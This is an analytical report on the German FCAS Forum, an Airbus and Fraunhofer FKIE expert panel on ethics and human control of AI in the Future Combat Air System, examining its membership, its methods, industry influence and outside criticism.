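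Some of the researchers also did public work for the forum. Franke gave a joint interview with General Funke, and in February 2023 Dahlmann was a guest on an online talk show about FCAS that Koch and Keisinger hosted for an international summit on military AI.

### Value-based engineering

Spiekermann made the clearest academic contribution, a method for turning values into technical requirements. In October 2020 she told the group that companies were desperately looking for ethical principles "they can sell to the press". In her method, value-based engineering, a team starts by defining the system and everyone it affects, including people who will never use it. The team examines who controls its partners and suppliers, and whether it will still have the necessary resources in the future. It then works with the people affected to identify the values at stake, often as many as 200, and management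 ranks them and chooses a few core values. Spiekermann wants the ranking to follow Kant's categorical imperative, the test of whether one could want everybody to act on the same principle. Finally, engineers translate the values into system requirements, either directly, through an analysis of risks, or step by step as they write the software. She said this approach reveals ten times as many potential problems as ordinary product planning.

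She also asked whether FCAS was about protection or power. The answer in the room was both.

Participants also objected to the method itself. They thought that any culture could follow the process but that each would end up with different values, which matters for an aircraft with three national owners. Someone doubted that a long-term analysis could allow for unforeseeable events. One remedy was a register of values and the decisions based on them, which the team could revise when expectations proved wrong. Time and money were harder to deal with, because companies under financial pressure put cost before quality. The sharpest criticism was that the method would only produce another industry list of principles, and that virtues would be a steadier basis. Spiekermann held that values do not depend on context, but participants gave the example of a surveillance camera, where data protection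 has a different weight in a hospital, a railway station and a private home. She could reply that the value stays the same and only its priority changes. That would be consistent with the theory, but the engineers would still have to set the priority for each kind of mission.

The argument came up again in April 2021, after Airbus engineers had tried to answer an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, with 131 questions in seven categories, for selected uses of AI in FCAS. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, someone objected that the list was so general that it would apply just as well to Facebook, and that no "ethics by design" could follow from it. The speaker said the group should instead go through each use in detail with the right people, including pilots, and give the engineers clear requirements. The minutes do not name the speaker, but it may have been Spiekermann, because the proposal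 is so close to her method.

She is not on any list after that meeting. The forum continued to work with her method, mainly through IEEE 7000, the engineering standard based on it. She held a workshop on the standard in February 2021 and a three-day training course in March 2023, according to Koch and Grohs's timeline. At the last listed meeting, the group heard reasons why the standard, which was written for civilian products, might not fully apply to FCAS, but the FCAS Forum's minutes do not include them. None of the published minutes contains a ranked list of values for FCAS, so there is better evidence that the engineers learned the method than that they applied it in full. The forum also did not bring in many of the people whom the system would affect indirectly, and no humanitarian organisation is on any list.

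### Technical research bodies

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, also took part. They stand somewhere between the engineers and the critics. DLR sent Dennis Göge, its head of security research, to the kick-off and Carl Wrede to every listed meeting after that. Wrede works at DLR's institute for protecting maritime infrastructure, where he studies whether highly autonomous systems are legal, ethically justified and acceptable to the public. Johannes Winter is on every list except the one for 2022. He ran the office of acatech's AI platform until that year, then joined L3S, an AI research centre. The platform was fairly close to government, as the federal research minister was one of its two chairs. Winter says he wants people to remain responsible for what they do with technology, however automated it becomes.

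### The writers

The writer Yvonne Hofstetter came only to the kick-off. After that, the forum's only writer was Nora Bossong, whose novel *Schutzzone* is about the United Nations. She joined in October 2020 and is on every list from then on. At her first meeting the convenors gave her fifteen minutes for "an external perspective". She said that as an author she had to plead for peace, but that the pacifism of the 1970s and 1980s no longer seemed tenable. She argued that the German lesson of "never again" could also be a reason to intervene, and gave the 1994 genocide in Rwanda as an example of what happens when outsiders stay away. The others had talked mostly about Russia and China, and she reminded them that the West was not blameless either in Africa, where foreign powers keep some regions unstable to get at their resources.

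She soon became less of an outsider. On 31 January 2022 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a leading national newspaper, published the article on AI in defence that she wrote with Koch and Rieks. In her chapter for the Adenauer Foundation's book, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she repeats her argument that Germans must interpret "never again" in light of the present.

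## How industry and civil society are balanced

Keisinger and Koch call society as a whole "crucial for success" and name political foundations, universities and think tanks as its representatives. They do not define success, so the claim is hard to test. It is easier to check how many participants came from these institutions, how much of the programme they had, and who wrote the forum's publications.

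### The head count

The table sorts the names in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* (2023) by employer. The row for October 2021 includes six people whom the convenors listed separately as experts on the demonstrator. "Others" are the writers Yvonne Hofstetter and Nora Bossong, the pilot and engineer Nicola Baumann (later Winter), and the retired American general Ben Hodges.

| Meeting | Names | State | Industry | Technical research bodies | Universities and think tanks | Foundations | Theologians and clergy | Others |
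|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| October 2020 | 30 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| April 2021 | 30 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2021 | 34 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2022 | 25 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| March 2023 | 29 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Industry's share more than doubled between October 2020 and October 2022, from 4 of 30 names to 8 of 25. Civil society, counting the writers but not the pilot or the general, fell from 12 names to 10 but kept its 40 per cent share. The state fell from 11 names to 4. Its October 2020 count was unusually high because a junior minister and two ambassadors came, but four is still below the usual seven. Civil society has between 38 and 43 per cent of the names on all six lists, so Airbus did not displace it.

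The industry side grew because of four people who worked on the demonstrator: Bernhard Krach and Christoph Vernaleken of Airbus, and Bert van Heukelom and Martin Lederer, the managing directors of the software firm Data Machine Intelligence Solutions (DMI). The convenors listed them as project experts in October 2021 and as ordinary participants a year later. Without them, industry would have had four names in October 2022, the same number as in 2020.

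Fraunhofer FKIE is harder to classify. It is a research institute, but it was also a supplier to Airbus, with which it convened the forum. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021), Airbus contracted the institute and DMI to develop the demonstrator. If Koch and his colleagues at the institute are counted with industry, industry had 5 names to civil society's 12 in October 2020, 10 to 10 in October 2022, and 7 to 12 in March 2023, so parity lasted for one listed meeting. One could also count them with the state, since the institute says it informally represented the defence ministry in debates about armed drones.

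Regular attendance probably mattered as much as numbers. The lists name 62 people, 20 of them only once. Eight are on all six:

- Bruno Fichefeux, Thomas Grohs and Florian Keisinger of Airbus
- Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer FKIE
- Jörg Rauber of the defence ministry
- the researchers Ulrike Franke and Frank Sauer
- the theologian Ellen Ueberschär

The convenors' organisations supplied half of the permanent core. Officials appear on two lists on average, and people from industry and civil society on a little over three. Of the 21 people on the first list, 11 are also on the last, and Rauber is the only official among those 11.

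Airbus employed eight of the eleven people in the industry column. The other three were the two DMI directors and Tassilo Singer of Capgemini. Airbus's chief executives, Dirk Hoke and later Michael Schoellhorn, usually came to give the welcome. Grohs, a former chief engineer of the Eurofighter, writes on the FCAS Forum's panel page that engineers want to exploit technology fully, but that what is possible is not always ethically or legally acceptable.

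Other companies that expected to put AI into FCAS were missing from the forum. Marischka (2023), in *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, a critical study for the anti-militarist association Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), describes a consortium of Hensoldt, Diehl Defence, ESG and Rohde & Schwarz that wanted to integrate AI into the control of the whole system. None of the four is on any list. The forum would have had to reach these suppliers some other way, even if it had convinced everyone at Airbus.

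### Who spoke

In October 2020, Bishop Overbeck, Spiekermann and Bossong shared 130 minutes of the working day, including discussion, while Koch and Grohs shared 75 minutes. Two years later, the agenda included no speakers from civil society. Singer had 60 minutes on humanitarian law. Airbus, Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI shared 75 minutes on the demonstrator, and Koch had 60 minutes on the IEEE 7000 standard.

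The March 2023 agenda was similar. Hodges spoke about military threats for just over an hour, the demonstrator got an hour and a half, and Koch discussed the standard again for 45 minutes. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's book got 15 minutes near the end. Sauer, in October 2021, was the last researcher from a university or think tank named on the agenda.

The group had asked for some of this focus on engineering. At the end of the October 2020 meeting, according to the FCAS Forum's minutes, someone proposed more time for discussion and narrower topics. The timeline by Koch and Grohs includes a decision in Bad Aibling to focus on engineering, and another in April 2021 to build the demonstrator. Long sessions on one piece of software gave everybody something definite to argue about, but they also meant that Airbus and its contractors chose the starting point, and a theologian or a lawyer could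 only react to it.

### Who wrote the forum's products

Azzano, Boria and seven colleagues wrote *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, the Airbus paper that the group discussed in April 2021. The forum's website introduces the nine as engineers who "self-organised", although one of them, Keisinger, was a historian who ran the company's FCAS campaign. The paper openly says that Airbus is engineering the system and so has "a direct handle" on its technical and operational parameters.

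The paper selects eight uses of AI, ranging from mission planning to cheaper maintenance. The published short version tests only target detection, recognition and identification, and only against two of the seven categories in the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI (transparency and accountability). About 90 per cent of the questions in those two categories applied, but the summary reports "full applicability" of the checklist. The categories left for later include human oversight, the forum's main subject.

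The paper is better on risks. Azzano and colleagues warn that faster decisions could escalate a fight, because each side would think it had less time to act, and that politicians could give AI-generated analyses too much authority. They also expect the uses of AI to converge "almost inevitably" towards more autonomy in parts of the system. An outside critic could have made many of these points, and Airbus deserves credit for publishing them, but the paper has no outside author.

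It is less clear who drafted the group's joint article of November 2020. The newspaper Behörden Spiegel had offered space for 8,000 characters, and the group planned to write in its own name, without naming individuals. The FCAS Forum published the article with the names of all 18 members at the end, but didn't say who drafted it. Ten of the 18 were from civil society and three from Airbus, so the membership looked more independent than the meetings were. The article describes the debate as a "critical self-affirmation of European strength". It is odd to see Ueberschär's name under that description, because she had asked whether the money for the aircraft would be better spent elsewhere. She may have agreed with it, or not thought it worth disputing.

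Fraunhofer FKIE announced that Airbus's contractors would build the demonstrator, a simulation, "jointly" with the forum. It said that former fighter pilots, Airbus engineers and forum representatives would work on it, and that it would lay the foundations for the "certification, admission and ethical approval of FCAS". According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, a participant asked in October 2021 how the simulation had come about and was told that the scenario was a concrete example, discussed with the air force. The members had agreed to have a demonstrator and commented on it at length, but there is little sign that they helped choose what it would demonstrate.

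Other writing came mostly from the same few people. The FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews* page has nine items, and only Overbeck's lecture features a civil society speaker alone. Bossong and Franke each appear there with a general, and Bossong also appears with Koch. Ueberschär's critique is elsewhere on the forum's website.

### Whether the outsiders changed anything

The minutes name presenters but rarely those who raised objections. This probably helped officials speak freely, and participants could correct the drafts before publication. But outsiders cannot tell whether a point came from Airbus or from a peace researcher, or whose points the engineers took up.

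According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, somebody pointed out in April 2021 that an enemy could defeat optical recognition by pulling a coloured tarpaulin over the vehicle. The demonstrator slides of October 2022 list covered weapons, camouflage and similar-looking civilian trucks among the difficulties of identification. But the engineers had brought up camouflage themselves in April 2021, so they may have included covered weapons even without the objection.

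A design requirement for FCAS that was traceable to the forum would be better evidence, but Koch and Grohs, the forum's convenors, do not give one. After almost four years, their timeline ends with a new technology roadmap planned for July 2023 and, beside it, the question "Umsetzung der AG-Einsichten?" (implementation of the group's insights?).

### Ueberschär's warning

Ueberschär had foreseen this difficulty in the paper she probably wrote for the first meeting. She welcomes the forum but thinks secrecy puts it in a dilemma. To give useful advice, the members would need to know how engineers plan to program the system, what rules it will follow in operations and what it should be able to do. The state withholds this information from such groups, for reasons she accepts as good. Without it, the members can only speak in generalities and will have little or no influence. The forum could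 then become an "Ethikwaschmaschine", an ethics-washing machine that makes a project look clean but has little credibility itself.

The forum would be useless if nobody listened to it, but influence over the engineers would be hard to justify. The people who build FCAS answer to the government and parliament, whereas the forum's members have no democratic mandate. This leaves them free to choose their topics and judge independently, but Ueberschär asks what would entitle them to shape a project that democratic institutions are supposed to steer.

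As a solution, she suggests that the forum's best opportunity is to provoke a critical public debate that leads to better political decisions. The members would need an audience for that, rather than a mandate or many secrets, but the audience they found consisted largely of specialists. Most of the outside events in Koch and Grohs's timeline were for NATO bodies, engineers, defence officials or the arms industry. The main exceptions were the article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and a German-Israeli discussion with the Heinrich Böll Foundation.

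The forum's published record is its strongest defence against the charge of ethics washing. The minutes include objections that a public relations department would have cut, such as the question of what exactly was ethical about the demonstrator. The demonstrator also avoids some of the secrecy by showing a Russian-made air defence vehicle in an invented battle near the Swiss town of Affoltern, which people without a security clearance can discuss. But this also makes it less like the real aircraft. In October 2021 the group heard that the software was perhaps "still far away from a real technical solution".

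Unpaid membership is a weaker defence, because it removes one reason to go easy on Airbus but not the attraction of regular access to generals and officials. Fraunhofer FKIE called the panel "independent" at its launch. That may well be true of individual members, but the convenors chaired the meetings and Airbus commissioned the main product. The FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), a set of Airbus's own slides from April 2021, more accurately describes the forum as "driven by Airbus and Fraunhofer".

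Airbus has also used the forum in its publicity. *Future Combat Air System FCAS enter the internet of military things* (2023), an Airbus article promoting the system's data network, raises the question of ethical criteria for AI and points to the expert commission in response. The article appeared in November, almost eight months after the last listed meeting, but is written in the present tense. Ueberschär had warned that the forum could be used this way, and Airbus could do so without any change to the design. Companies advertise their good works, though, and this does not prove that the discussions were a sham.

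### The French comparison

In October 2020 a participant compared the forum favourably with the French defence ethics committee. The participant said that about 80 per cent of the French members came from the defence ministry and that the committee had been "quite invisible to the outside world", while the German forum included foundations and the wider public.

The remark about the committee's invisibility was fair. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces asked recipients of its *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense* not to pass it on, because it had not yet announced who was on the committee. The claim that 80 per cent of the members were the ministry's people is doubtful. The minutes give no source for it, and earlier in the same session the diplomat John Reyels had described the committee as having "equal representation". The committee's president, Bernard Pêcheur, came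 from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and its vice-president, Henri Bentégeat, was a retired chief of the defence staff. A later list from the ministry also includes a professor of management. The figure might be about right if it counted retired officers and former officials as the ministry's people, but it is too uncertain to repeat as fact.

The French also handled secrecy differently. According to a speech published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, the minister told the members when she installed the committee that they all had clearance for defence secrets or soon would, and that she expected real freedom of tone and thought. A committee like this is closer to the state, but its members can look at actual plans.

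In April 2021 the French committee also published an opinion that France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and set conditions for partially autonomous ones. Two months later France and Germany proposed much the same division at the UN talks in Geneva, though France may already have been moving toward this position. The German forum, which has a broader membership, has published no comparable opinion on what Germany should give up.

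### Critics outside the forum

Marischka's study is the most detailed outside criticism of the forum discussed here. It relies heavily on the forum's own documents, which he calls an important source because so much else about AI in FCAS is secret. He concedes that the group seriously wants humans to be involved in decisions about lethal force and wants the system's design to guarantee it, but he doubts whether the group could prevail. Keeping a human in the decision takes time, and he asks why France and Spain should accept an aircraft that would be slower than its rivals and harder to sell.

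Marischka's criticism of the demonstrator is partly right. The software shows, for example, 87 per cent confidence that a vehicle is a target, and the user chooses to attack it, ignore it or ask for a review. Marischka remarks that this is apparently what "responsible human control" means. He finds no sign that the system would estimate civilian casualties, and nothing in the published material contradicts him, although participants did ask how AI could help to tell civilian from military targets. He is less fair when he writes that rules of engagement could set the percentage for an attack. Somebody did suggest this, but he leaves out the legal answer that rules of engagement never set such a percentage.

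Marischka also writes that the forum said little about AI in electronic warfare, where machines jam and deceive each other at great speed, or about whether a human should have to approve attacks on unmanned enemy systems. He considers the gap on electronic warfare more serious because the French also meant the fighter to carry nuclear weapons. His point about nuclear weapons is strong. The group discussed French and German attitudes to them in October 2020, but none of the published minutes records a discussion of what AI should be allowed to do aboard an aircraft that carries them.

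His most serious charge is that the forum works towards defining human control broadly and autonomous weapons narrowly, which does a disservice to international efforts at regulation. As evidence he cites the newspaper article by Bossong, General Rieks and Koch, which calls "autonomous weapon systems" a politically charged catchphrase and "deliberately misleading". However, those are the words of three participants, not of the group. Sauer and Anja Dahlmann, who attended more meetings than Rieks, study the regulation of these weapons. But the article is on the forum's website, and the forum has not published a reply from either of them.

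No group that campaigns against autonomous weapons is on any participant list. Azzano and colleagues write that the forum was "in exchange" with people from organisations including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and had repeatedly presented its approach. Presenting to critics gives them much less of a role than including them as participants, who could have questioned the demonstrator before it was built. The forum could also have invited opponents of the aircraft. Marischka's early 2023 article for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung includes a photograph of a 2021 protest against FCAS at the Social Democrats' headquarters and reports that several German organisations were preparing a campaign.

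It is unclear whether such groups would have come. Marischka objects to the project itself, which he sees as the start of an arms race, and a better procedure for building the aircraft would not address that. The forum's researchers took a different view. Christian Mölling, who is on five of the six lists, told the radio station Deutschlandfunk in May 2023 that the experience with new technology was valuable in itself, and that FCAS could bring some benefit even if it failed to produce an aircraft. Marischka quotes this as a warning that military AI would advance even if the fighter never flew.
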